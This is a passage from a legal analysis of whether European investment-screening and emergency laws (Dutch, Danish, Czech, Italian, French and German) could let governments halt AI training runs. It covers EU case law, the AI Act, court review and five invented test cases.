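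If the minister fears the model itself, stopping the run would not make more chips or servers available. The minister could argue that a model capable of cyberattacks might shut down power stations and so make electricity and medicines scarce. The act's wording leaves some room for this argument, because it does not expressly require the restricted good to be the one at risk of shortage. But almost any danger can make something scarce, so the argument would apply very widely, and Karremans himself described the act as an exceptional tool for when other laws are not enough.

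Another difficulty is whether model weights count as goods. The current act follows the Dutch civil code, which defines goods as physical objects and property rights. Processors and patents clearly qualify. A file of weights is not obviously a physical object or a property right, although the disk that holds it is a physical object.

Having to pay compensation might also discourage the government. A laboratory that had to leave €1 billion worth of processors idle for six months could claim a very large sum from the state.

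### Danish review of contracts

The Danish Investment Screening Act applies to "special financial agreements" as well as investments. According to the Danish Business Authority's *Activities covered by the Investment Screening Act*, these fall into three groups:

- joint ventures for research and development
- agreements to supply materials, products or components, including software
- agreements to operate or maintain buildings, facilities, installations or systems

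The agreement must also give the foreign party control of the Danish company or significant influence over it. According to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, prior authorisation is mandatory if the foreign party comes from outside the EU and the European Free Trade Association and the Danish company works in one of five particularly sensitive sectors. These include critical technology, where an AI laboratory would most naturally belong, and critical infrastructure. The Danish Business Authority's English version of the executive order also includes non-profit research bodies, so a foreign company could not avoid the rules by making its agreement with one of them.

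The Danish rule exempts a single delivery and any standard agreement that the authority has approved, according to White & Case's *Foreign direct investment reviews 2021* (2021). Whether the rule covers a contract depends on how much power the contract gives the foreign party. Companies do not have to report their purchases as such, unlike under Italy's control of purchasing plans.

The Danish Business Authority has published guidance on how investors can gain influence over a company without buying shares. Its examples include long-term loans, purchases of the company's assets, and agreements that let a foreign investor make significant decisions about the company's management, operations, finances or development. A foreign cloud provider that could decide which models a Danish laboratory trained would be making decisions about development.

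The following examples assume that the Danish company works in a sensitive sector and that the other party is American.

| Agreement | Does it fit one of the groups? | Does it give the American party influence? |
|---|---|---|
| A laboratory rents processors abroad for three months on ordinary terms | Doubtful | Very unlikely, because the laboratory decides what to train |
| A provider runs the laboratory's own cluster for five years and must approve each large run | Yes, operation of a system | Probably |
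| A software company builds its product on a licensed model | Probably, supply of software | Usually not, but perhaps if the licensor can dictate how the product develops |
| Two laboratories train a model together, and the American one chooses its size and data | Yes, if they form a research joint venture | Probably |

Selling a licence for a Danish model is harder to classify. An American customer that receives a copy of the weights does not normally gain influence over the laboratory, but it might if it bought exclusive rights to the laboratory's only model and could decide what the engineers worked on next.

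Even where the act applies, the Danish authorities review the agreement, not the training. If they refused the five-year operating contract, the laboratory could operate the cluster with its own staff. They might instead approve the contract on condition that the provider give up its right to approve large training runs. That would remove the foreign influence, but it would also leave no outsider able to block a run.

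Companies rarely apply for approval of agreements. By 30 June 2023 the authority had received 25 mandatory applications for agreements and 206 for investments, according to Chambers' *The FDI Screening Regime in Denmark in 2025* (2025). The authorities had intervened in only two cases. They approved one investment with conditions and refused another, which they later allowed, so no Danish prohibition was in force in 2025.

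In *FDI Screening*, the Danish defence procurement agency (DALO) warns suppliers that they may need the Danish Business Authority's approval before signing a contract that concerns critical infrastructure. A foreign company that wanted to run AI systems for the Danish armed forces might need the same approval.

### The Czech order against Emposat

In March 2025 the Czech government adopted a resolution under its screening law to stop Emposat, a Chinese company with a satellite ground station in the South Moravian village of Vlkoš, from continuing its investment. Chambers' *Merger Control 2025* (2025) reports that the government instructed the Ministry of Industry and Trade to issue the prohibition, the first since the law took effect in May 2021. The legal news service MLex attached the government's decision to its notice, *Emposat blocked from Czech investment under screening rules* (2025).

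The investment included building and running a station with a 7.3-metre antenna. The Czech news agency ČTK described the decision as a ban on operating the station (Expats.cz, *Czechia bans Chinese satellite station in Moravia*, 2025). The ministry would not discuss the details. According to TVP World's *Czech authorities block Chinese satellite investment over spy fears*, sources told the Czech website Seznam Zprávy that the government had acted on warnings from the intelligence services.

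Pekasat, the Czech company that runs the site, described Emposat as a tenant and denied any operational or financial link to it, but this did not save the project. Under Czech law, control includes an investor's ability to exercise ownership rights over the assets it uses for a business, as well as access to systems or technologies that matter for national security, according to Chambers' *Doing Business In... 2026* (2026). An investor may therefore come under the law without owning shares in a Czech company.

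The ministry can open a review on its own initiative up to five years after an investor completes an investment, according to the law firm CMS's *Czech Republic expands the pool for mandatory FDI screening*. If the ministry finds a danger to security or public order, it can propose that the government prohibit the investment. The law therefore allows a ban on an existing investment, at least within that period.

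The nearest AI equivalent to Emposat would be an American laboratory that put its own processors in a Czech data centre in 2025. If the Czech government decided in 2028 that the processors threatened national security, it could forbid the laboratory to continue the investment. Because the investment consists entirely of operating the processors, the laboratory would presumably have to switch them off or sell them, and any training run on them would end.

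If the laboratory had instead bought a Czech AI company with its own engineers and machines, the government could end the American ownership, but a Czech buyer could then take over the company and finish the training run. A laboratory that rented Czech machines by the hour could argue that it had made no investment.

Emposat was also easy to ban. TVP World quotes an assessment that its investment had "minimal impact on employment and the economy". Losing a large AI cluster would harm the economy more, and the cluster's American owner would be more likely than a company suspected of spying to have an allied government's support.

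### Owners, contracts and management decisions

The Dutch, Danish and Czech powers differ most in what the authorities can control once a company is already operating.

| Power | Foreign owner | Contract | Management decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch Wet Vifo | When an investor gains control or significant influence | Not as such | No |
| Dutch Goods Availability Act | The owner's nationality does not matter | If it would move or change goods that must stay available | Yes, if the decision changes such goods or their use |
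| Enterprise Chamber | It can place the shares under an administrator | It can annul company decisions after finding mismanagement | Yes, through directors it appoints or suspends |
| Danish Investment Screening Act | When an investor gains control or significant influence | Yes, if it gives a foreign party such influence | No |
| Czech screening law | Yes, up to five years after the investment | Only if it gives a foreign investor control | Not individually, but a ban can end the investor's whole activity |

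Only the two Dutch powers outside the screening law can cover a single management decision at a company without foreign owners. The Czech power could end a training run more completely than either of them, if the foreign investor owns the machines and the government acts in time.

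## What kind of threat justifies intervention, and how courts check it

To stop a training run, a government has to name a danger that its screening law recognises. The laws of Italy, France and Germany all recognise dangers to national defence and public security. But officials usually have to show that the danger comes from a purchase or another specific act, and a powerful model may be just as dangerous whoever owns the laboratory. Judges seldom reject a government's view that a danger exists, but they are stricter about whether the law applied and whether the order went too far.

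### The grounds in the three laws

In the recitals of its 2026 screening regulation, the European Union notes "substantial differences" in the criteria member states use to assess investments. The laws of Italy, France and Germany differ in the interests they protect and in how likely harm must be before the government can intervene.

| Power | Protected interests | Required danger |
|---|---|---|
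| Italy, Article 1 (defence) | Essential interests of defence and national security | A threat of serious harm |
| Italy, Article 2, veto over company decisions | Security and functioning of networks and facilities; continuity of supplies | A threat of serious harm, in an exceptional situation that no sector-specific law regulates |
| Italy, Article 2, share purchases | The same, and also public order and public security | A threat of serious harm, or a danger to public order or security |
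| France, refusal of an investment | Public authority, public order, public security, national defence | Conditions would not be enough to protect these interests |
| France, interim measures after a breach | The same | The interests are compromised or likely to be |
| Germany, cross-sector review | Public order or security in Germany or another EU state; certain EU projects | The purchase is likely to impair them |
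| Germany, section 6 orders | The interests listed in section 4 | A danger in an individual case |

Italy and Germany have both lowered how likely harm must be before the government can intervene. The first version of Italy's golden power decree, the Italian government's *Dl 21 2012* (2012), required an "actual threat" (*minaccia effettiva*) of serious harm to defence. By December 2022, the consolidated version, the Italian government's *Decreto-legge 15 marzo 2012, n. 21* (2012), no longer included the word "actual". Until 2020, Germany's economics ministry had to show that a purchase endangered public order or security. Since then, it has only had to show that the purchase is likely to impair them. Both governments can therefore act on a forecast of harm, as they would have to with an AI model that does not exist yet.

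None of the laws sets a numerical threshold for how likely the harm must be. Suppose experts see a 5 percent chance that a new model will help someone shut down a power grid. In everyday language, that does not make an impairment "likely". Section 6 instead requires a "danger", and German courts traditionally accept a lower probability when the possible harm is greater. The Italian phrase "threat of serious harm" could be read the same way. A 5 percent chance of a national blackout might then justify intervention, even though the same chance of a small data leak would not.

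In Italy, the government can rely on public security under Article 2 only when someone buys shares. Law 4 of 2026 did not change this, because its amendment on economic and financial security, which Bassan quotes, replaced only the words that describe the danger. For any other decision by a civilian laboratory, the government has to show a threat to networks or supplies.

### Whether the danger must come from the deal

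The main objection to using screening to halt AI is that officials are supposed to examine the risk that a particular investor or transaction adds. Suppose they estimate a 2 percent chance that a laboratory's next model will contribute to a major cyberattack. If a foreign fund bought 30 percent of the shares, the chance would rise to 2.1 percent, because the fund might leak the weights. Blocking the purchase would remove only the extra 0.1 percentage points. Stopping the training run would remove the whole risk, but the fund is responsible for only a small part of it. If the laboratory could not afford the run without the fund's money, however, blocking the purchase would also stop the run.

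The Italian criteria for share purchases support the objection, because they mostly describe the buyer. Under Article 1, the government considers the buyer's potential influence, its finances and business plan, and any links to countries that do not respect democracy or the rule of law. Article 2 adds three circumstances:

- a government outside the EU controls the buyer
- the buyer has already been involved in activities that affected security or public order in an EU state
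- there is a serious risk that the buyer will engage in illegal or criminal activities

Italian judges have also emphasised the identity of the parties. In January 2023 the Council of State upheld the government's veto of the sale of the seed company Verisem to Syngenta, which belongs to a Chinese state-owned group. The court held that whether a transaction is strategic may depend on the parties, perhaps more than on the asset. It added that the government may consider future geopolitical scenarios and may refuse to help countries that are merely competitors. This reasoning gives the government wide discretion when the buyer is foreign, but does little to justify intervention when the owners are Italian pension funds.

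The best reply to the objection is that some provisions concern the asset or the act as well as the buyer. When the Italian government considers vetoing a decision by a defence company, Article 1 tells it to take account of:

- the subject of the decision and the strategic importance of the assets or companies being transferred
- whether the resulting arrangement protects the integrity of the defence and national security system
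- the security of military information
- Italy's international interests
- the protection of Italian territory, borders and critical infrastructure

Most of these points make sense even if there is no buyer. If the board of a laboratory that works for the armed forces decided to convert its military data centre to train a model for cyberattacks, the government could argue that the decision itself endangered critical infrastructure. The phrase about assets "being transferred" (*oggetto di trasferimento*) weakens this argument, because it suggests that the law was meant for assets that change hands. The decision would also have to fall under Article 1, which does not name a change of use.

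The reply is weaker for civilian AI companies. Article 2 also refers to the arrangement that results from an act or operation, but the government may only ask whether that arrangement secures supplies and keeps networks and facilities safe and working. The government could point to another paragraph, under which it lists AI and other technologies to check for dangers to "security and public order" in general, but that paragraph governs which assets go on the list. The paragraph on vetoes names only networks, facilities and supplies, and a court that interprets the law strictly would probably follow the veto paragraph.

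Even the provisions about assets mostly protect those assets from harm. The recitals of the EU's 2019 screening regulation, for example, mention infrastructure, technologies and inputs whose disruption, failure, loss or destruction would have a significant impact. A government that wants to halt AI development instead fears what will happen if the model works.

German and French law offer partial ways around the objection. A section 6 order in Germany can apply to an act in foreign trade, such as sending weights abroad, regardless of who owns the laboratory. In France, the minister's representative can block any harmful decision once an investor has broken the rules. Neither power requires the danger to come from a buyer, but the government still needs a cross-border act in Germany or an earlier breach in France.

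### The EU rulings on vague powers and weak threats

EU law limits these powers because they can restrict two EU treaty freedoms, the free movement of capital and the freedom to set up or buy a business in another member state. The Court of Justice has considered what justifies such a restriction in two relevant rulings.

The first is *Commission v Italy* (C-326/07) of 26 March 2009, about Italy's old golden shares. A 2004 decree listed the dangers that allowed the government to act, including energy shortages and risks to public services, defence and public order. Besides opposing share purchases, the government could already veto decisions such as a merger, a dissolution or a change of corporate purpose.

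The court found the criteria too general and imprecise. The decree did not link the listed dangers to particular powers or describe the concrete circumstances in which the government could use them, so investors could not tell when it might intervene. The decree's commitment to respect EU law did not fix this. A company's ability to go to court afterwards was not enough either, because judges need objective criteria to check a decision against.

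When Italy replaced its golden share in 2012, it relied on a 2002 ruling in which the court accepted a Belgian one. According to Bassan, the ruling became the model because the state had to name the protected interests in advance, give reasons, and use objective criteria that investors could foresee and courts could check. The Belgian minister could oppose certain decisions about strategic energy assets after the company had made them. The ruling therefore gives some support to specific powers over assets and decisions.

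The Lazio court held in the UniCredit case that the current Italian law meets these standards, provided that the government justifies each decision properly. Bassan is more sceptical. He estimates that the sectors under the golden power now make up about 65 percent of the Italian economy, and he fears that the government can now bring almost anything under the law.

An order to stop a training run would be open to a similar complaint. Italy has listed critical AI technologies but has not published criteria for deciding when training a model becomes a threat. A laboratory could reasonably argue that it could not have foreseen a veto. The government would have a stronger defence if it had announced, for example, that it would examine every run above 10²⁶ operations for specified abilities, such as attacking power grids.

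The second ruling, *Xella* (C-106/22) of 13 July 2023, concerns how serious a threat must be. Xella Magyarország, a Hungarian maker of building materials, wanted to buy a quarry that produced gravel, sand and clay. A Bermuda company owned Xella through companies in Germany and Luxembourg. The Hungarian government blocked the purchase because it feared for local supplies of these materials, although Xella already bought about 90 percent of what the quarry produced.

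The court ruled that the prohibition breached Xella's freedom of establishment. A state can rely on public security only if there is a "genuine and sufficiently serious threat" to a fundamental interest of society. The Court of Justice of the European Union (2023) said in its press release that local gravel supplies are not such an interest, unlike supplies of petroleum, telecommunications and energy. It added that the acquisition could not cause a serious enough threat in any case.

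A government that feared cyberattacks or biological weapons could easily name a fundamental interest. Meeting the court's second point would be harder, because the judges asked what the *acquisition* could cause. If Hungary had blocked the purchase of an AI laboratory instead, it would have had to explain how the new owner made an attack more likely. The judges did not specify what a government must show when it vetoes a company's own decision, but a court would probably also ask what that decision could cause.

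*Xella* gives more protection to investors who buy through an EU subsidiary than to those who buy directly from outside the EU. The court treated the buyer as an EU company even though its owner was in Bermuda, and according to Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Check out my gravel pit* (2023), the 2019 screening regulation does not apply to such buyers unless they are circumventing the rules. OpenAI's Irish subsidiary could therefore use the ruling to defend buying an Italian start-up, but OpenAI could not rely on freedom of establishment if it took control directly from the United States. From 2028 the new EU regulation will require member states to screen investments by foreign-controlled EU subsidiaries in certain fields, but the treaty freedoms will still limit what governments can do after the screening.

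A purely Italian laboratory might have the least protection under EU law, because the treaty freedoms generally apply only where a case is connected with another member state. An Italian company that trains a model in Milan for its Italian owners may have no such connection. It would then have to rely mainly on the Italian constitution, which protects private enterprise, and on the limits in the golden power law.

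Article 21 of the EU Merger Regulation also applies to large mergers. Only the European Commission may assess how such a merger affects competition, but a member state may take appropriate measures to protect public security, media pluralism or the soundness of financial companies. To protect any other interest, it must first get the Commission's approval. In a preliminary assessment of 14 July 2025, the Commission wrote that Italy should have notified it of the UniCredit conditions and waited for approval before imposing them. It also said that a state must give precise evidence of a claimed threat and analyse whether its response is proportionate. Bassan objects that a merger can threaten security even if it doesn't harm competition. If a large American company bought a major European AI laboratory and the government capped the laboratory's training, the Commission could ask for the same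 kind of evidence. Article 21 would not apply if nobody were buying the laboratory.

### Whether the AI Act takes over

Because Article 2 allows a veto only where sector-specific law leaves a gap, the Italian government's power over a civilian laboratory depends partly on what the AI Act already regulates. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act against providers of general-purpose models. It can:

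1. demand documents and evaluate a model
2. require the provider to comply with its duties
3. require it to reduce risks, if an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk in the EU
4. restrict the model's availability on the market, or have the provider withdraw or recall it

The fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

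These powers mostly do not reach a model that is still in training. The Commission can keep a model off the EU market, but a company can continue to train a model it is not yet selling. Article 2(8) of the AI Act also excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. A laboratory that uses a finished model only for its own research may be outside the Commission's market powers for the same reason.

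Some duties start earlier, though. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold of 10²⁵ operations. It may know this before training ends, because it has to reserve the computers in advance. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission also counted a model's life from the start of its large pretraining run. The Commission could therefore learn about a run while it is under way and might ask how the company is managing the risks. An order to stop the run would be much harder to justify because of the exclusion for development. If a company continued to train a model that it had already released, the Commission could at least restrict the released version.

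Both sides could use this gap in an Italian case. The government would argue that the golden power remains available because no sector-specific law regulates training before release. The laboratory would answer that the EU deliberately left research free, and that a deliberate exemption is itself a form of regulation. As with conditions on training, the government's argument is stronger if its concern is national security. If its concern is the general safety of models, the laboratory has a good case that the EU has already decided when the authorities may intervene.

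Law 4 of 2026 leaves open whether the AI Act counts as sector-specific rules. It could, because the law introduces its two examples of such rules, banking supervision and merger control, with "including" (*ivi inclusa*). The wording for share purchases is more favourable to the government. Andersen's *Approfondimento Golden power* (2026) explains that the government may rely on public security in these cases if other rules do not *adequately* protect the state, even if those rules regulate the situation to some extent. The government could argue that a power to withdraw a model from sale is inadequate when the danger is theft of the weights during training.

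Article 1 has no such exception for sector-specific law, so the AI Act would be less of an obstacle at a laboratory with strategic defence work. The French and German laws have no general clause of this kind either. Judges could still consider the AI Act when deciding whether an order is necessary, much as the Lazio court asked in the UniCredit case whether another legal instrument could achieve the same purpose.

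The AI Act and the golden power would conflict less before a model's release than after it. Once the model is on the market, the Commission can restrict it, and a national order based on the same risk would seem to duplicate that power.

### How closely courts review security judgments

Italian law gives administrative judges full power to review golden power decisions. Bassan says that in practice they review how the government uses the power but not whether it should use it. He thinks this puts the law's compatibility with EU law at risk, because full court review was one of the reasons the system was acceptable in 2012.

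The Manta case shows how cautious the judges are. The Lazio court distinguished the officials' investigation from the cabinet's final decision, which it called highly discretionary. It said that the cabinet's job was to decide whether a project harms the state's primary interests, and that a court that repeated the assessment would be taking the government's place. According to the Presidenza del Consiglio dei ministri, the judges looked only for obvious illogicality, missing or inadequate reasons, and factual errors.

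A laboratory would therefore gain little by presenting experts who thought its model was safe. It would do better to show that officials had confused two models, ignored test results or relied on a danger unrelated to the decision they vetoed. In its 2025 opinions on TIM, the Council of State required a careful investigation and adequate reasons but left the conclusion to the government. A decree would probably fail these requirements if it merely called advanced AI dangerous, and would have a better chance if it cited specific tests of the laboratory's previous model.

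Italian courts are stricter about what triggers the law and how long conditions last, as the Cedacri and UniCredit judgments show. In an AI case, the laboratory would be more likely to win by arguing that starting a training run is not a reviewable decision, or that a two-year ban is too long, than by disputing the danger.

In France, the minister's orders after a breach are subject to *plein contentieux*, a form of review in which the judge can change a decision as well as annul it. A court could, for example, shorten a representative's mandate or narrow a ban on transferring weights. An investor challenging an ordinary refusal can only ask the court to annul it. French judges check the procedure, the facts and the law in these cases, but they tend to give the government wide discretion on defence and security. Published rulings on refused investments are rare, so it is hard to say how wide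 that discretion is.

In a case brought by the Church of Scientology, the Conseil d'État asked the Court of Justice about an older French rule that required authorisation for foreign investments that threatened public order or security. In 2000, the Court held that the rule was too vague because investors could not tell when they needed permission. It later cited this judgment, among other cases, in *Xella* for the requirement that a threat be genuine.

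German courts probably examine the government's reasoning most closely. In principle they decide for themselves what "public order or security" means and whether the facts are correct, but they leave the government some room for forecasts about foreign and security policy. A court could review whether a laboratory planned to send its weights to Singapore, but might accept the ministry's view of what a foreign government would do with them. Few acquisition cases reach judgment. In November 2023, the Berlin administrative court annulled the ministry's ban on a Chinese takeover of the ventilator maker Heyer Medical because of procedural errors, not because it saw no danger.

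Secrecy makes court review harder in all three countries. Italian rules exclude golden power files from public access. In January 2025 the Council of State refused to let a regional councillor see documents about the sale of a hospital company in Molise. It noted that the councillor did not need them for a lawsuit, so a laboratory challenging an order would have a stronger claim. In France, administrative judges normally cannot read classified documents unless the government declassifies them. In Germany, a special panel of judges can decide whether an authority may withhold its files. If the evidence against a model came from an intelligence service, the laboratory might never see the test results that led to the order.

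How long a lawsuit takes may matter as much as its result. The Lazio court ruled on the UniCredit conditions after 85 days and on the Manta veto after a little over seven months. Cedacri waited more than two years for the Council of State to annul the conditions on its pledge. A laboratory whose four-month training run was stopped would need a court to suspend the order quickly, because its competitors might have trained better models long before it won the case.

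## Five test cases for stopping a training run

The five cases below are invented. No government is known to have used these powers to stop a training run, and no court has ruled on such an order, so the answers are legal arguments based on the wording of the laws and on cases from other industries. They also depend on timing, because a run may finish in three months and some reviews take longer.

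### Time limits and penalties

| | Italy | France | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to decide | 45 days from a complete filing | 30 working days, then 45 more for a closer examination | 2 months to open a review, then 4 months from receiving all documents |
| Extensions | One pause of up to 10 days for answers from the parties, one of up to 20 days for answers from others, and a pause for comments from the EU | No fixed extension | 3 months in difficult cases and 1 more for defence; the clock also stops for further questions and negotiations |
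| Must the deal wait? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the buyer has to notify the ministry |
| If the government does not answer | The deal is approved | The application is rejected | The deal is cleared |
| Can the government act without a filing? | Only if someone broke the duty to file; the decree sets no final date | Only if an investor broke the rules; no final date | Yes, up to 5 years after the contract |
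| Penalties | Up to twice the value of the deal, and at least 1 percent of the companies' combined turnover | Up to the highest of twice the investment, 10 percent of the French company's turnover, or €5 million (€1 million for an individual) | Criminal penalties for voting or passing on sensitive information too early; fines of up to €500,000 for lesser offences |

The Italian figures are from UNCTAD's translation of the golden power decree, and the French ones are from Articles R151-6 and L151-3-2 of the Monetary and Financial Code. The German time limits are from section 14a of the Foreign Trade and Payments Act, which RespectUs reproduces. The German fine is from an extract published by the Bundesbank, the central bank. The Deutscher Bundestag reports that parliament has since amended the penalty sections, mainly to implement an EU directive, so the amount may have changed.

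A full French review lasts 75 working days, or about 15 weeks, which is longer than a 90-day training run. The French minister can block a deal by not answering, whereas the Italian cabinet must decide before its deadline. A German review concerning defence can take ten months, even without pauses.

If a company in Italy hides a deal, the 45-day period for officials to act begins only after they establish that the company broke its duty to notify. A laboratory could therefore gain weeks by not filing, but it would risk being fined and having the deal made void.

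### Prohibiting a run and stopping the computers

An order can make a training run unlawful, but the computers continue until someone stops them. The government can try to bring this about in four ways:

| Type of order | Who has to obey | What happens to the computers |
|---|---|---|
| Block money | The investor, and sometimes the laboratory | They run until the laboratory can no longer pay for them |
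| Block a transfer | Whoever is sending the model weights | They continue as before |
| Replace management | The owners, or a trustee acting in their place | They stop if the new managers tell the engineers to stop them |
| Switch off computers | The laboratory or the data centre | They stop, but saved copies of the model remain |

Investment screening mostly gives governments the first two kinds of order. The laws rely on fines, nullity and the loss of voting rights to make companies obey, and contain little about what officials should do if the engineers carry on anyway. Once officials have a valid order, Germany's general law on enforcing administrative orders lets them impose coercive fines, have the required act done at the company's expense and, as a last resort, use direct force.

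Officials would also have to know which computers to stop. In Italy, the coordination group that reviews cases can demand information and documents from private companies, including those outside the deal. For example, it could ask a cloud provider how many processors a laboratory is renting. The prime minister's office can also call on the Guardia di Finanza, Italy's financial police, which has its own investigative powers.

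### 1. A French laboratory with French owners

A Paris laboratory belongs to its founders, who are French and live in France, and to French pension funds. It supplies software to the army and trains its models on its own processors. On day 40 of a 90-day run, the laboratory tests a saved copy of the unfinished model and finds that the model can break into the control systems of power stations. The government wants the run to stop.

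The laboratory's work is sensitive, and the danger to public security is about as clear as such a danger can be. But the order fails because no foreigner has invested in the laboratory, so nothing triggers screening. The French golden share does not help either, because the laboratory did not exist on the 2018 cut-off date.

The minister therefore cannot use screening powers on day 40 or any later day of the run unless a foreign investor appears. If an American fund applied on day 50 to buy 30 percent of the votes, the minister could refuse. The laboratory would not get the fund's money, but it has already paid for its processors and would probably finish the run.

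The answer could change if officials discovered that a foreign company secretly controlled one of the pension funds and that the fund should have asked for authorisation. The minister could then order the fund to undo its investment and appoint a representative inside the laboratory. The investor normally has 15 days to respond before the minister issues an order, according to French Business Law's *Article L151-3-1*, but the minister can skip this step in an emergency or if there is an imminent threat to public security. If officials sent the fund a formal notice on day 42, the minister could issue an ordinary order on day 57 or an emergency order on day 42.

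The representative could then block the laboratory's next harmful decision, but the board might have approved the whole run months earlier. If one of the founders moved to San Francisco during the run, that would give the minister no new power. French citizens who live abroad count as foreign investors, but the minister can only review an investment, and moving abroad is not one.

### 2. An Italian laboratory that takes foreign money during a run

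A Turin laboratory with critical AI technology starts a 90-day training run on rented processors. The run is expected to use 3 × 10²⁵ operations, three times the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. The laboratory has enough cash for 60 days. On day 3, an American fund agrees to pay €150 million for newly issued shares that will give it 20 percent of the company. On day 10, the parties send the government a complete notification.

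The screening rules cover both the laboratory and the fund, and the purchase clearly triggers a review. Officials send the laboratory one request for information, on day 30, and the laboratory takes the full ten days to answer.

| Day | What happens | Review days used | Share of the run completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The run starts | – | – |
| 10 | The government receives the notification | 0 | 11% |
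| 30 | Officials ask for information, and the clock stops | 20 | 33% |
| 40 | The laboratory answers, and the clock starts again | 20 | 44% |
| 60 | The laboratory's own cash runs out | 40 | 67% |
| 65 | The government's deadline | 45 | 72% |
| 90 | The run is due to end | – | 100% |

If the laboratory finds enough money to continue past day 60, it will have performed about 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations by the deadline. A veto on day 65 would therefore come too late to keep the model below the AI Act's threshold, though the model would be unfinished.

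If officials also asked the cloud provider for information on day 45 and waited 20 days for an answer, the deadline would move to day 85, five days before the end of the run. If the European Commission or another member state announced that it would comment on the investment, the review period would pause again until the comments arrived. The Italian government may decide without waiting for them if security requires an immediate decision.

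The decree sets a basic period of 45 days, but the law firm Squire Patton Boggs describes them as working days. Forty-five working days are nine weeks, so with the same ten-day pause the deadline would fall around day 83. If officials also waited 20 days for the cloud provider, the training run would end before the review did.

The cabinet can decide before its deadline, but three weeks from a complete filing to a decree would be fast for a case that several ministries have to investigate, so day 31 is a realistic earliest date. The strongest order would be an approval with conditions that bind the laboratory itself, such as a duty to pause the run until it has secured the model weights.

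As with other conditions on training, the government would find it hardest to show that the danger comes from the purchase. The laboratory can prove that it started the run before the fund signed anything. The risk of the fund obtaining the weights would support a pause to improve security, but not a permanent ban.

The waiting period may affect the computers before the government decides anything. The decree suspends the fund's voting rights and allows the purchase to go ahead after the deadline. Squire Patton Boggs warns of penalties for completing a deal earlier, so a careful fund would not pay before day 65. The laboratory runs out of cash on day 60. Without a five-day loan, the cloud provider may switch off the processors.

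A better-prepared laboratory would avoid this problem. According to Squire Patton Boggs, the parties can file using a preliminary document, such as a letter of intent, if it sets out the main terms clearly enough. The laboratory could file two months before the run, so that the review is finished when the run starts. It could also borrow from an Italian bank and sell the shares after day 90.

### 3. A Munich subsidiary whose American parent trains in Texas

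An American laboratory founded a subsidiary in Munich in 2024. The subsidiary's 200 engineers write training software and monitor the parent's runs, but the parent owns the processors and keeps them in Texas. The German government believes the model now in training will be dangerous.

Acquisition review does not apply, because the parent set up the subsidiary and never bought a German company. The ministry's strongest power is an individual order under section 6, which applies to foreign trade. The engineers' work clearly qualifies, because German law treats sending software to Texas as an export and counts advice by telephone or over the internet as technical support. The ministry could forbid the subsidiary from sending code to its parent or helping to operate the run remotely.

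The ministry could act within days. In 2022 it issued the Gazprom Germania order four days after the unknown company Palmary gained control. If it learned about the Texas run on day 40, it could realistically issue an order on day 44, at least if it had already gathered its evidence.

The order would stop the work in Munich, but the processors in Texas would keep running. This is a legal problem as well as a practical one, because an order must be able to reduce the danger. If American engineers can take over the monitoring the same afternoon, the subsidiary can argue that the order harms its business and protects nobody. The ministry would have a stronger argument if only the Munich team could repair the training software, since the run might then fail at the next serious error.

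Replacing the subsidiary's managers would not change this. Germany's new trusteeship rule is meant for Russian-owned companies under sanctions. A speaker at a committee hearing, recorded in the Bundestag's *Protokoll der 20. Sitzung* (2025), explained that the ministry wanted to use an exemption the EU had created in July 2025. It lifts a ban on doing business with Russian-controlled companies if a member state puts them under a trustee. Even if a trustee could take charge of the Munich company, the parent in Texas would not have to follow the trustee's instructions.

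The result would be different if the subsidiary rented the Texas processors in its own name. Section 6 allows the ministry to restrict how a particular company uses its money, so the ministry could stop the rental payments from Munich. The American data centre might then switch off the processors, unless the parent took over the contract. The parent could probably do that in less time than the ministry took to prepare the order.

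### 4. A German laboratory about to send weights abroad

A Berlin laboratory has finished training a model that is good at cyberattacks. On Monday the economics ministry learns that the laboratory has agreed to sell a copy of the weights to a company in Singapore and plans to send it on Friday.

A section 6 order fits this case best. The sale is an export, the order can name the model and the buyer, and the ministry can act without waiting for a filing. In an emergency it only has to consult the foreign ministry, the finance ministry and the central bank, so it could issue the order on Wednesday. It could also require a licence for the transfer, which is milder than a ban. Until the laboratory had that licence, the sale would be void under section 15 of the Act.

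The weakest part of the ministry's case is its claim of danger. It would have to explain what this buyer might do with this model and, because the laboratory has already signed the contract, show that the threat to a protected interest is serious. An intelligence report that the buyer works for a hostile government would probably be enough. If the buyer were an ordinary bank that wanted to test its own defences, a court might find that the ministry should have imposed only security requirements.

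The ministry might have a second power if the buyer wanted more than a copy of the model. According to UNCTAD's version of the Foreign Trade and Payments Ordinance, acquisition review covers the purchase of a definable part of a company's operations, or of all the essential equipment needed to keep that part going. This would probably include a buyer that took over the cyberattack model, its exclusive rights and the team behind it. Receiving a copy would not be enough, because the laboratory could continue its business as before.

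The difference matters because a purchase that the buyer must report to the ministry is subject to a waiting period, during which the laboratory may not give the buyer sensitive information. The ministry can also extend this ban to other company data by declaring them significant. Even without a separate prohibition, the weights would have to stay in Berlin for months, and anyone who sent them could face criminal charges.

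Both powers block only a transfer, so the laboratory could start training a successor model the same Friday. The order also has to come before the transfer is complete. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which the laboratory could send to Singapore in about 27 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. A new order on Saturday would not bring the file back, though the ministry could still punish a breach of existing rules.

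### 5. A laboratory already bound by conditions

An American fund buys 60 percent of a Grenoble laboratory for €500 million. The French minister approves the purchase on one main condition: the fund must ensure that the laboratory reports any planned training run above 10²⁶ operations thirty days in advance and does not start the run until officials have checked how it protects its model weights. A year later, the laboratory starts a 90-day run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations without telling anyone, and officials find out on day 20.

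This case favours the government most, because the condition covers the run itself. The minister can order the fund to comply because it has broken its obligations, and does not have to argue that starting a computation is an investment.

Officials could send a formal notice on day 22 and an order on day 37. By then the laboratory would have completed about 41 percent of the run, or 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. If the missing security check created an urgent danger, for example because someone was already trying to steal the weights, the minister could issue the order on day 22.

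The strongest order would direct the fund to comply with the condition and would appoint a representative to block further harmful decisions. According to an information sheet from the Préfecture du Territoire de Belfort, a local office of the French state, the minister can attach a periodic penalty to such an order, so each day of delay costs the fund money. If the fund still refused, the minister could order it to sell its shares or the sensitive part of the business, as French Business Law's *Article R151-13* explains.

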